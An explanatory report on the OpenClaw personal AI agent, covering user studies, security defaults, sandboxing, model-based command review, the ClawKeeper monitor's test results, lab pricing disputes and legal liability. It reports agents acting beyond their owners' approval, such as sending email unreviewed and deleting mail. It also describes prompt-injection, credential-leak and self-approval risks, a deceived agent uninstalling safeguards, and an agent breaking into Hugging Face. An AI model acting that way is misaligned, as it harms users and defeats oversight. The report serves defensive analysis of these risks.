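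The researchers read 240 excerpts closely to learn what users did next. After a failure, people rarely gave up. They switched to another model or host, or gave the agent easier jobs. Those with high bills moved to a different payment plan or a leaner agent. Some users who were happy with their agents gave them more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for theirs. These excerpts show the range of responses but not how common each was.

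### Regret after a successful task

People can care about approving an action beforehand even when the agent does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this. After each task, they rated it from 1 to 5.

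| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing parts | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

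The agent sent the email without showing it to anyone, and all 20 students named this as a risk, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked before acting. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but had still expected to review it first. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file they hadn't asked for.

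The researchers suggest that the students objected because other people would see the email and nobody could take it back. That is plausible, but the students also rated the email task least successful, so some of their distrust may have been about quality. The assignment task is a weak comparison too, because the agent identified a file but did not submit it. The study covered 20 students from one department, so it describes the reaction better than it shows how common it is. Fifteen of the students asked for better previews, and nine would use such an agent only for low-risk personal tasks.

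### What careful users do

Experienced users tend to decide what an agent may do on its own before they give it a job. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that she sorts tasks into those to hand over completely, those that need a quick review, and those that stay with a person. Beginners are more likely to connect everything and find out the consequences later, as Newton did in his first ten minutes. One Reddit user broke their agents almost daily until the user stopped treating settings changes as "scratch work".

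Most of the precautions are cheap. Zheng and colleagues recommend several of them to people without technical training:

| Precaution | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate computer account and mailbox for the agent | Mistakes reach only what the owner has shared | The agent can mishandle what it has |
| A backup before any large clean-up | Deleted or altered files | A backup cannot recall an email or a payment |
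| Prepaid credit with a monthly limit | Bills from loops | A useful job may stop halfway |
| Permission to read or draft, but not to send or delete | Unwanted messages and deletions | Summaries and drafts may be wrong |
| Approval before sending, deleting or paying | Actions the owner would refuse | The owner may approve without reading |

A spending limit needs little evidence to support it, since an agent cannot spend credit its owner hasn't bought. Scientific American reported that one early user planned to give their agent a card preloaded with $100. Backups also need little evidence, provided the agent cannot delete them.

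There is less evidence that the other precautions prevent harm in ordinary homes, because nobody seems to have compared households with and without them. In the Reddit study, the value at issue was met in 67.7 per cent of posts about human oversight, compared with 54.6 per cent of all posts. Users who described tasks that went well had often set limits in advance, such as running the agent on a rented server away from their own files, or requiring that "nothing sends without a human". This evidence is only suggestive, since careful people may also choose easier tasks or better models. Zhao and colleagues' fixed rules on tool requests provide firmer support, and would apply equally to an agent that had misunderstood its owner.

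In the Reddit posts, people rarely minded setting a limit beforehand or checking the result afterwards, but they disliked being interrupted to approve steps they had already authorised, or being asked on a screen they could not see. Someone who wants the agent to work overnight will be tempted to turn those questions off. It is safer to have the agent prepare emails and deletions overnight and for the user to approve them together in the morning.

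## How the software has been made safer and what is still off by default

The OpenClaw project has added many protections. Some apply to everyone, but others help only operators who switch them on. A new installation runs shell commands without asking and outside a sandbox, so an owner who wants the agent to hold its emails and deletions until morning has to change its settings.

| Layer | What a new installation does | What the operator has to arrange |
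|---|---|---|
| Who can message the agent | Sends strangers a pairing code on most chat apps | Separate gateways for people who don't trust each other |
| Which tools it can use | Allows shell commands, but shows what an outside plugin wants before installing it | A narrower permission mode for a session |
| Approval | Runs shell commands without asking | A list of permitted commands, with a person or a model reviewing the rest |
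| Passwords and keys | Hides common kinds of credential in many logs and error messages | Protected entries in the Secret Store, or a separate password manager |
| Sandbox | Does not use one | Docker or another sandbox |
| Network | Usually accepts connections only from its own machine | Limits on where the agent can send data |
| Security audit | Includes the command | Somebody to run it |

### Messages, guests and tools

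A pairing code keeps a stranger's message from reaching the model, and approving a new contact takes the owner very little effort. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the security notes for version 2.0, removing a phone or laptop now also ends its old access. The software also warns operators whose lists of permitted people contain changeable usernames that no longer have any effect. Another new default, which favours convenience, automatically approves a machine on a private network if OpenClaw can confirm the machine's identity over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. An owner who wants to approve every machine by hand has to turn that off.

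Version 2.0 also introduced shared sessions, which let several people work with the agent in one live conversation. According to TechSpot, an administrator can let someone read, suggest, draft or participate fully. A parent could let a teenager suggest tasks without giving them full control. These controls are still designed for gateways where everyone is trustworthy. If a guest's new session requires a sandbox, it gets a separate one, but any sessions it starts are not separated in the same way.

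The operator can now set each session's tool access to read-only, guarded, workspace or full. A narrower mode limits the damage a deceived agent can do in that session, but may also prevent the agent from finishing its next job. Sessions that predate the upgrade keep their previous permissions unless the operator chooses a mode.

New users get a review screen when they install an outside plugin. It lists the access the plugin requests, and OpenClaw prompts them again if an update requests more. Plugins that come with OpenClaw skip this review, and those already running before the upgrade keep their access. The screen also can't show whether a plugin's code is malicious.

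### Approval before commands

OpenClaw has five settings for shell commands on the operator's own machine, and the last is the default:

| Setting | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | It runs only if it is on the operator's list |
| Ask | It runs if listed; otherwise OpenClaw asks a person |
| Auto | It runs if listed; otherwise a model reviews it and may refer it to a person |
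| Full | It runs without an ordinary prompt |

In spring 2026, the project introduced "auto", in which a model reviews the agent's commands, as a compromise between constant interruptions and no checks. As OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains, the reviewer receives the command, the folder it would run in and some technical details, but not the conversation that led to it. This gives an attacker fewer chances to mislead the reviewer, but it also means the reviewer can't check whether the owner asked for the command. The owner can choose a stronger model for reviews than for everyday work. At first, the reviewer could approve only low-risk commands. By November, it could also approve medium-risk ones and tell the agent why it refused a command.

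The maintainers wrote, "We are not changing the default today." They said they would consider making "auto" the default for more users if it proved useful, but did not want to take choices away from operators.

Waiting for approval slows the agent down, especially at night. If a command needs a person's answer and OpenClaw can't reach anyone, it blocks the command by default. Version 2.0 lets owners answer from a phone or an Apple Watch. They can also approve a recurring job once, and OpenClaw asks again if the command changes. Before running an approved script, OpenClaw checks that it hasn't changed, but the script may load other software that has.

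An agent that controls the mouse could try to approve its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks its built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' control software. The approval settings apply to commands, so they don't stop the agent from sending a message to the wrong person through its messaging tool.

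### Passwords and keys

Version 2.0 added a Secret Store with two kinds of entry. The agent's commands can read an "Agent-readable" value, so they can also print it or send it to someone. A "Protected" value stays out of the text the model sees, so a hostile email can't trick the model into repeating it. The gateway can insert the real key into a command's outgoing web request, but only if the operator has approved the destination.

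The substitution works only for encrypted web requests from commands on the gateway's machine, and only if the program making the request uses the gateway's proxy. It does not work inside containers, so operators can't rely on it for commands that run in the Docker sandbox, another of the main protections.

OpenClaw acknowledges that the stored values are "not encrypted at rest". They are on the disk in readable form, and only the file permissions on OpenClaw's folder protect them. The agent's commands normally run under the same user account as OpenClaw, so those permissions don't keep the agent out. A manipulated agent could in principle read the keys that the gateway hides from it.

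Encryption would help if someone stole a backup of the folder, but it would help less against the agent, because the gateway has to decrypt the keys overnight without anyone typing a password. OpenClaw can also get credentials from 1Password or Vault, two products for storing secrets, if the owner sets one up.

### The sandbox

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, from May, describes three modes. "Off" is the default. "Non-main" sandboxes group chats and other side conversations but not the owner's main chat, and "all" sandboxes every session. Once the operator turns sandboxing on, OpenClaw normally runs the agent's tools in an isolated Docker container.

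The standard container has its own working folder and no network connection. Commands inside it do not inherit the host's environment variables, where many people keep access keys. An attacker who tricked the agent into running a malicious script there would have trouble finding anything valuable or sending it out. The gateway and any tools the operator exempts run outside the container. The maintainers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but recommend it in OpenClaw's June documentation for limiting the damage "when the model does something dumb".

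The same restrictions would have blocked some of the agent's most impressive early feats, such as the transcriptions it made for Béchard and Steinberger, both of which needed internet access. Setting up the sandbox also takes work, because the owner needs Docker and has to build the container with a script or a typed command. Some skills need software that the standard container lacks.

Version 2.0 improved the sandbox but left it off by default. Code from outside contributors now goes through initial preparation in a sandbox meant for untrusted code, but the agent's ordinary commands still run directly on the owner's machine. An earlier release, *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*, had blocked by default a setting that let a sandbox share another container's network, but this helped only people who already used the sandbox.

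On OpenClaw's main security page, the maintainers call their defaults "conservative" and assure operators who keep them that they are "in good shape". This is fair for the settings that keep strangers out, but much less convincing for the settings for commands and sandboxing.

### Network limits and the audit

OpenClaw's web tools block some addresses that could give a malicious page access to private machines. OpenClaw also labels text from web pages, searches and plugins as untrusted before the model reads it. Both protections are on by default, but the maintainers acknowledge that hostile text can still influence the model.

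Neither protection controls where a shell command sends data. Outside a sandbox, a command can upload a file to almost any server the computer can reach. The rules for the agent's browser also don't cover pop-ups or background requests. An operator can restrict traffic that goes through the gateway's proxy to a list of approved destinations, or use the Docker sandbox and cut off the network. Either can break a task that needs a website the operator did not expect.

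OpenClaw also has a built-in security audit, which an operator runs by typing a command. It checks the installation against a list of known problems, rates their severity and can repair some of them. It is useful for finding insecure options that someone turned on during setup and forgot, but beginners may not know the command exists. Because the audit examines settings, it can't predict whether a particular email will fool the model.

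### Version 2.0 and the releases after it

Version 2.0 made installation easier for every new user, but operators had to opt in to much of the added security. According to Rudolph, people can now finish setting up the agent by talking to it, but a beginner who has never heard of a sandbox is unlikely to ask for one. Dotson (2026), in *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, notes that users still had to secure their installations themselves.

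The next major release shortened the setup again. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* describes a "Quick Start" that can reuse the owner's existing access to a model and open the control page after one choice. It runs the agent only until the owner stops it, and installing the agent as a permanent background service is a separate step. This default is safer for someone who only wants to try the software.

Another default changed on 10 November, when OpenClaw version 2026.9.37 stopped automatically attaching photos and screenshots from paired devices to its replies, according to *OpenClaw Release Notes*, a collection of the project's announcements compiled by Releasebot (2026). That version added later fixes to the software as it stood in late September, for people who wanted security fixes without moving to the newest release. This could suit owners who avoid updates because they break things, but the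 maintainers had already retired that line of releases and published the update as an exception.

Version 2026.11.3, released the same day, added no new options or features. One of its fixes stopped some helper programs from receiving passwords they did not need. Every owner gets these improvements by updating, but the default for shell commands stayed the same.

### Designs that start with isolation

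Some developers built their software around a sandbox from the start. VentureBeat lists container isolation as NanoClaw's main protection while it runs, and puts the code to audit by hand at about 500 lines. A competent programmer could read that in an afternoon, which nobody could do with OpenClaw. A household without a programmer would still have to trust someone else's review of the code.

IronClaw runs its tools in WebAssembly, a format for programs that cannot reach files or the network unless the software running them provides access. Its tools receive specific permissions, which VentureBeat calls "capability grants". This design also lets software outside the sandbox add a password to a request without showing it to the tool, much as OpenClaw's gateway does with a Protected value. This works best if the tools have no other way to reach the stored password.

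NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw with OpenShell, NVIDIA's own sandbox. OpenClaw can also use OpenShell directly for its tools, although according to its May documentation the agent's browser could not yet run there. By default, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before running a command and copies it back afterwards. If the operator allows changes to the workspace, an attack inside the sandbox could therefore plant a false memory that is copied to the owner's machine with the other files. Protective software can also bring its own vulnerabilities, such as NemoClaw's flawed connection to Ollama, described earlier.

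These designs have a clear advantage because a beginner gets the isolation without finding a setting. VentureBeat's comparison lists features but does not measure how many attacks each product stops.

### What a measured defence achieved

Zhao and colleagues' fixed rules and the GuardianClaw checklist, both discussed earlier, are among the few defences with published test results. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader system with three parts. The first adds safety instructions to the agent's context. The second is a plugin that checks settings, records activity and looks for changes to important files. The third is a "watcher", a separate OpenClaw agent that monitors the main agent and can pause it until the owner confirms an action.

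The watcher addresses a weakness of safety skills and plugins, which is that a deceived agent might uninstall them. It also needs more computing power than any other part, about as much as a second OpenClaw if it runs at home. Running it on a remote server means sending the agent's conversations there.

The researchers wrote 20 attacks in each of seven categories and ran them on clean OpenClaw installations that used the model GLM-5 and were protected by either ClawKeeper or one of seven rival tools. Two people judged whether the tool had detected and blocked each attack without interfering with legitimate functions.

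| Attack | Best rival | ClawKeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 65% | 90% |
| Leaking passwords or private data | 70% | 85% |
| Exceeding permissions | 60% | 85% |
| Dangerous commands | 45% | 90% |
| Changing configuration files | 65% | 90% |
| Exploiting unsafe settings | 65% | 85% |
| Malicious skills | 60% | 90% |

ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks, but the results are imprecise because each category had only 20 cases. A score of 90 per cent means 18 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 70 to 97 per cent. ClawKeeper's lead in preventing leaks was only three cases. The comparison also favours ClawKeeper because it combines functions from several existing tools, while the researchers tested each rival by itself, even though an owner could install more than one.

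The biggest gap in the ClawKeeper experiment is the lack of reported results for OpenClaw without any added defence. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GLM-5 resisted most hostile emails by itself, so the model's own resistance may account for some of ClawKeeper's 90 per cent score against hidden instructions. The two studies used different attacks and scoring, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much ClawKeeper helped.

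The researchers also wrote both the defence and the attacks, and they did not report how often ClawKeeper interrupted ordinary work. The results are good evidence that several layers can catch attacks that a single tool misses, but weak evidence that a household would be 90 per cent safe, especially against an attacker who had studied ClawKeeper.

### Why the safest settings spread slowly

Each extra setup question gives newcomers a reason to give up, while a missing sandbox causes no trouble until something goes wrong. The easiest configuration therefore has an advantage in tutorials, demonstrations and word of mouth. Shea-Blymyer, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), said that more access makes an agent both more fun and more dangerous. A developer who restricts access by default risks losing users to a rival whose agent seems to do more.

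Companies have stronger reasons than households to pay for restrictions, because a breach can expose customers' data and bring legal claims. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* advises security chiefs to send the agent's logs to a central monitoring system, look for unusual behaviour and follow a US government catalogue of security controls. This requires staff who can read the alerts and act on them, which a family running the agent on a Mac mini does not have.

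Hobbyists can still benefit from work done for companies, because much of it goes into the same free program. OpenClaw promotes "auto" as the best fit for businesses, but anyone can turn it on. Most home users probably get only the protections that are on by default. There seem to be no published figures on how many owners have turned on "auto" or the sandbox.

Most of the protections that have become defaults, such as pairing codes, plugin reviews and private screenshots, leave the agent able to do nearly everything it could do before. Sandboxes and command approval take away some of its freedom to act, which is much of what attracted people to it.

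One intermediate option is to put group chats in a sandbox and leave the owner's private chat alone, but this would require Docker or something similar on every machine, which is a real obstacle for beginners. Another is to use "auto" for new installations only, so existing users' jobs would keep working. This needs no container, but it would add a model call for many commands and occasional questions for the owner. The case for accepting these extra calls and questions has become stronger as installation has become easier, because more of the people who install OpenClaw may never open its security settings.

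## How AI labs, employers and governments have responded

An AI lab can change its model's behaviour for every customer at once, including OpenClaw owners who never open the security settings.

### What a lab controls inside someone else's agent

If the agent that moved the dentist's appointment runs on Claude, Anthropic's training largely determines which requests the model refuses. Anthropic can also enforce limits on its own servers. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a guide to using Claude with the software, some requests that Sonnet 5.5 declines for reasons such as cybersecurity go to the older Sonnet 5 instead. With several newer Claude models, a harness can't force the use of a particular tool, so OpenClaw can only ask for it in the prompt.

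Anthropic sets the price, decides which models an account can use, and can close the account. It can also monitor what reaches its servers, including the owner's preferences, memories and messages, which the harness sends with each call. Anthropic might notice a model's request to delete 300 emails there, but it could not easily tell whether the owner wanted this. It also cannot add a confirmation prompt, remove the agent's access to the mailbox or correct a false entry in MEMORY.md.

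An open-weight model running at home takes away most of the lab's remaining control:

| | Commercial model on a lab's servers | Open-weight model on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The lab's training and server checks | The original training, which anyone with the weights can alter |
| Price and access | The lab sets both | The owner pays for hardware and electricity |
| Monitoring | The lab can inspect what the harness sends | The model's developer sees nothing |
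| Changes to the model | The lab can improve or withdraw it | The owner can keep the same version indefinitely |
| Tools, permissions, memory and agent updates | The operator | The operator |

An owner who runs the model locally gains privacy and a model that nobody can take away, but has to replace the model to get better resistance to new attacks. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can still lose access, because the host can close the account even if the developer cannot.

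Refusals can also hinder people with good reasons to ask. *Nvidia Throws Its Support Behind OpenAI, Open AI, and… Super-Closed AI?* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said that closed models could not tell its defenders from attackers and refused to help, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, which an attacker could also have used.

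Labs have recently taken over more of the harness. OpenClaw now runs OpenAI's models by default through Codex, OpenAI's agent software. OpenClaw still handles the chat apps, memory and scheduled jobs, but OpenAI writes the part that repeatedly calls the model. Users can also get Codex's controls, including a reviewer called Guardian that checks individual actions. Claude subscribers can similarly run their agent through Claude Code, although OpenClaw still controls tool approvals.

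### Subscriptions and outside agents

Anthropic's first known objection to the project was about its name, Clawdbot. A longer dispute followed over how people paid for the model.

Labs sell access in two main ways. They charge a fixed monthly price for a subscription with a usage limit, or they charge for every token a program uses through an API key, which identifies the customer's account. Fixed prices are easier to offer when most customers stay well below their limits. An agent may use more of its limit than a person would because it can run all night, for example checking the inbox every half hour.

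In mid-February 2026, Anthropic banned outside tools from using the login tokens of Claude subscribers, according to Tech Digest. Anthropic then emailed customers to say that subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw and similar harnesses on 4 April, which suggests that many people had continued despite the ban. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems".

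Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay separately for its usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs rose by up to 50 times for some customers. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who had relied on the agent daily, and was a self-described demanding user, put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day, or about $750 to $1,500 a month.

Anthropic soon relented. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported that, by 21 April, OpenClaw's documentation said Anthropic staff had allowed it to work through Claude Code again. In May, Anthropic announced that outside agents would use a separate pool of credits, which VentureBeat called a major reversal. Anthropic paused that plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that, for now, subscribers' use through third-party apps still counts towards their ordinary limits.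 Since 7 October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly credits for use with an API key.

The current rules are still hard to follow. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from routing requests through subscription logins on their users' behalf. OpenClaw's main method seems to comply, because it starts the user's own copy of Claude Code, which handles the login. But OpenClaw also lets users paste in a long-lived subscription token, and its requests then carry a Claude Code version number. This second method is much harder to reconcile with the rule. Anthropic may enforce the rule without notice, so a household that relies on a token could find that its agent has stopped working.

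Google was stricter. In late February, it cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform. According to VentureBeat, Google complained that their heavy token use degraded the service for everyone else. Some were paying $250 a month for Google's top plan, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Several claimed to have lost their whole Google accounts, which is much worse than losing access to a model because an account may also hold email and photos. Google later promised clear steps for restoring accounts but kept the ban.

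In the Google developer forum thread *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, a reply quotes terms that list using OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as an example of a violation. In another thread, *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI*, a developer asked whether an outside tool could start Google's unmodified program, much as OpenClaw does with Claude Code.

Both companies had a fair complaint about cost, since they had set their fixed prices for one person's use, not for an agent that runs all night. They also sell their own agents, so they benefit when an outside agent becomes more expensive. OpenAI, by contrast, let people run OpenClaw on their ChatGPT subscriptions, which gave customers unhappy with Anthropic an alternative.

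Prices can also affect safety. A million input tokens cost $4 with Claude Opus 5.5 but 10 cents with the smaller Haiku 5.5, as long as each prompt stays under 100,000 tokens. An owner with a high bill has good reason to switch, and may not check whether the cheaper model resists hostile emails just as well.

### OpenAI and the foundation

In mid-February, OpenAI hired Steinberger to work on personal agents. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with the company's continued support. In the blog post *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger described his next aim as "an agent that even my mum can use", which he thought would require access to the newest models and more work on safety. OpenAI was already sponsoring the project,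 according to his statement quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*.

The OpenClaw Foundation is now a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American legal category for charities. It has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits. When OpenClaw introduced the foundation in the summer, it named ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. The University of Michigan was the largest donor, and other major donors included OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company, but the announcement did not include amounts. These charities normally have to file public annual returns, so more detail should eventually be available.

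OpenAI has a lot of influence over the foundation, though it doesn't own it. The company donates money, pays for model use and provides a tool that looks for security flaws. It also employs Steinberger, who runs a team there called Claw Labs and, in the foundation's words, "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". The foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every lab, but the project's chief decision-maker works for one of those labs.

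OpenAI has shown little sign so far of using this position against its rivals. OpenClaw's guide to Claude covers Anthropic's newest models in detail, and Tencent and Red Hat pay people to work on the project. The licence offers further protection, because anyone unhappy with the foundation's decisions can copy the code and develop it separately. They would still have to find maintainers, and many users might never hear of the new version.

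### The labs' own personal agents

OpenAI also competes with the project it supports. ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Wired report, says that OpenAI introduced a set of always-on agents called Dots at its developer conference in September. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026) summarises an Axios report on rival products from Meta, Apple, SpaceXAI and a start-up called Instinct. Le Fil IA's *Meilleurs agents IA personnels en 2026* (2026) gives some prices from late November.

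| Agent | Company | Price or main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Google | $19.99 a month in the US, as part of the AI Pro plan |
| Dots | OpenAI | Works continuously and offers help without a request |
| Muse | Meta | Free, with paid tiers at $20 and $100 |
| Grok Bot | SpaceXAI | Runs on its own cloud computer and signs in to the user's apps |
| Siri | Apple | An overhaul of the existing assistant |

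By mid-October, Siegler (2026) was calling the competition "a full-on war" in *The AI Assistant Wars*. Siegler thinks earlier assistants struggled partly because people didn't know what to ask for, and that agents that make suggestions unprompted may overcome this. OpenClaw had offered scheduled jobs and chat apps months earlier, so the labs were partly catching up with it.

A family that chooses one of these products doesn't have to configure a gateway or install security updates, and has one company to complain to. In exchange, the family lets the company decide what the agent may do and what it costs. Open-source agents can still compete on quality, at least in a November ranking of agents on memory, security and cost. Le Fil IA reports that Hermes Agent came first and OpenClaw second.

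### Employers

In February, Wired reported that a Meta executive had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their ordinary work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He considered the software unpredictable and feared a privacy breach. The instruction went to one team and does not show that Meta imposed a company-wide ban. Summer Yue, also of Meta, had the trouble with her inbox later that month.

Microsoft's view seemed to change quickly. In March, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called OpenClaw innovative but told investors that releasing it would be "considered Microsoft launching a virus", Reworked reports. Omar Shahine, a Microsoft executive who had been using the software at home, had already demonstrated it to colleagues. By the end of the month, he had a new job bringing personal agents to Microsoft's office software.

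As of 1 May, more than 3,000 Microsoft employees were using ClawPilot, an internal desktop program inspired by OpenClaw, each day, up from 100 a week earlier, according to GeekWire. Meanwhile, Microsoft's Defender security team was advising people to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and not to run it on a standard work or personal computer.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft changed the software before offering it to customers as Scout, which it introduced in June. Microsoft treats the container that holds the agent as untrusted and keeps identities, login tokens and rules outside it. The agent has its own identity, so a company can tell its actions from the employee's. Users also have to approve every action that writes or changes something, according to Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad*. OpenClaw does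 not require approval for commands by default.

Scout launched as an experimental release for companies in Microsoft's early-access programme, and each company's administrators had to set it up first. Households have no equivalent administrator, though Shahine took similar precautions at home. He gave his agent its own email address and Apple ID, then split it into three agents with different permissions.

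### Governments

Chinese authorities both restricted and encouraged OpenClaw. The industry ministry warned in February that a badly configured installation could be a security risk. In March, the central government moved to stop state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running it on office computers, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and heavy energy use. At about the same time, local governments announced support for OpenClaw businesses. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the central government was protecting its own records while the local governments hoped for jobs and investment.

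Elsewhere, officials have mostly published advice, such as the CERT-EU notice on "DeepSeek-Claw" that Ou and colleagues describe, IMDA's guidance on the privileges an agent inherits, and the Spanish and American entries on OpenClaw's flaws. None of this stops someone from running an agent at home. Security staff are far more likely to see the advice than someone who installed OpenClaw after watching a video, though IMDA's point about privileges matters just as much to that person.

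### Who is legally answerable

No court seems to have published a decision on harm caused by an OpenClaw agent. Existing law gives some indication of how such a case might go, and the operator is usually the easiest person to sue.

OpenClaw's MIT licence supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. An owner whose agent deletes the family photos would therefore find it very hard to recover anything from the volunteers who wrote the code. The licence has less force against someone who never accepted it, such as the person who lost a gym reservation when another user's agent cancelled it. That person could try to prove the developers negligent, but would probably find it simpler to blame the agent's owner, who chose the software, gave it access and asked for the booking.

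The owner is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the agent acted alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The decision doesn't bind other courts and involved a company rather than a household, but the reasoning applies fairly well to home users. A California law, AB 316, goes further. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant did something wrong.

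Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, a program can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. An owner who gives an agent a payment card should expect to pay for what it orders, unless the seller or the card company agrees to a refund.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the damage but doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which will normally protect volunteers and may well protect the foundation. The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds the same code into something it sells. If a manufacturer ships a mini PC with OpenClaw installed and a defect in the software destroys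 the buyer's personal files, the manufacturer may have to pay.

Many of the harms these agents can cause would still fall outside the directive. It covers injury, damaged property and the loss of data not used for work, but a leaked mailbox or an unwanted bill is not enough by itself to support a claim. The buyer would also have to show that the product was defective, which is difficult if the agent followed instructions in a hostile email and the maintainers had warned that this could happen.

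Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, places duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide lasting support for free software that businesses use. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to fit this description. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but the act exempts them from fines and does not compensate anyone. Most of the act's requirements apply from December 2027.

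A lab that sells access to a model has no open-source exemption. But someone suing it would have to show how much of the harm came from the model rather than from the harness, the skills or the owner's settings. In the case of Yue's inbox, the cause could have been the summary that dropped her instruction, a model that ignored it, or the permission to delete mail, and a different party was responsible for each.

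### User control and missing responsibility

The first argument for open agents is that they work for their owners. The foundation wants people to have an agent that "answers to you and you alone". 404 Media obtained an internal Microsoft plan for Scout whose first phase was to "make people addicted", and plans like that are a reason someone might prefer an agent whose code they can inspect. An open harness also lets its owner switch between companies' models. When Anthropic raised the cost of running OpenClaw on Claude, people could move to another company's model and keep their memory files. Customers of a hosted agent might have had to start again.

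The argument is also about competition. A programmer in Austria showed demand for an always-on personal agent, and the largest technology companies followed within a year. In July, Nvidia formed an alliance to promote open models and security tools, with OpenClaw and Microsoft among its first members. Some of the members also signed a letter warning that premature restrictions on open-weight models could stifle competition. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it had an interest in whether they were restricted.

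Critics can accept all of this and still object to how the software reaches people. It was reasonable in January to expect programmers to limit the damage themselves, but it is much less reasonable to expect this of beginners who don't know they have that responsibility. The agent can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, for example by insulting a neighbour or leaking a friend's messages.

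A registered charity now employs people who fix flaws in OpenClaw and publish advisories, but nobody has a duty to keep a particular installation safe or to pay when it fails. Making volunteers liable would be a poor remedy, because many would stop contributing and the existing code would stay in circulation without them. It would be better to hold liable the companies that sell hosted versions and preinstalled machines. They profit from beginners, choose the settings those beginners start with, and could turn on a sandbox by default.

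A product can be unsafe even when a company stands behind it. Tencent's QClaw did worst of the six products that Wang, Gao and colleagues tested. Legal responsibility would help most if it gave companies like Tencent a reason to make their versions safer before an accident, and it is not yet clear whether the new European rules can do that.

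## How far the comparison with early Linux holds

Some of OpenClaw's supporters expect it to become safe without pressure from courts or regulators, and they point to Linux as the precedent. Linus Torvalds began Linux, a free operating system, in 1991 while he was a student in Helsinki. It now runs most internet servers, and its core, the kernel, is inside every Android phone. Like OpenClaw, Linux started as one programmer's side project and soon attracted volunteers. For several years its standard installation was also easy to break into.

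### What supporters claim

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At the company's March 2026 conference, he called OpenClaw "essentially the operating system of agentic computers", according to Fierce Network. He argued that it gives companies a common foundation to build on, as Linux did, and that each of them now needs an OpenClaw strategy. Earlier that month he had called it "probably the single most important release of software", according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026).

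Nvidia makes money if Huang is right, because agents that run all night use a lot of computing power and Nvidia sells the processors. In the same speech, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027. NVIDIA's running account of the conference (2026) also advertised a "build-a-claw" event, where visitors could set up an agent and buy a DGX Spark, the company's small AI computer. Nvidia gives away NemoClaw, its protected version of OpenClaw, "because the margins are in the silicon", as UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) puts it.

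Huang pointed out that an agent on a company network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, and said, "Obviously, this can't possibly be allowed." He relied on NemoClaw's restrictions, rather than on open code, to make agents safe.

Ash Bhatia, who organised an OpenClaw meetup in Boston, relies on the comparison with early Linux. "Open systems harden over time," Bhatia writes in *OpenClaw: Personal AI Operating System* (2026), with Linux as "the definitive example". The usual reasoning is that when anyone can read the code, more people can find and fix its flaws.

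The UN University essay focuses more on who will use agents. It credits OpenClaw with making them usable by anyone who can type a WhatsApp message, and describes the software as "almost certainly, a preview of what all software is about to become".

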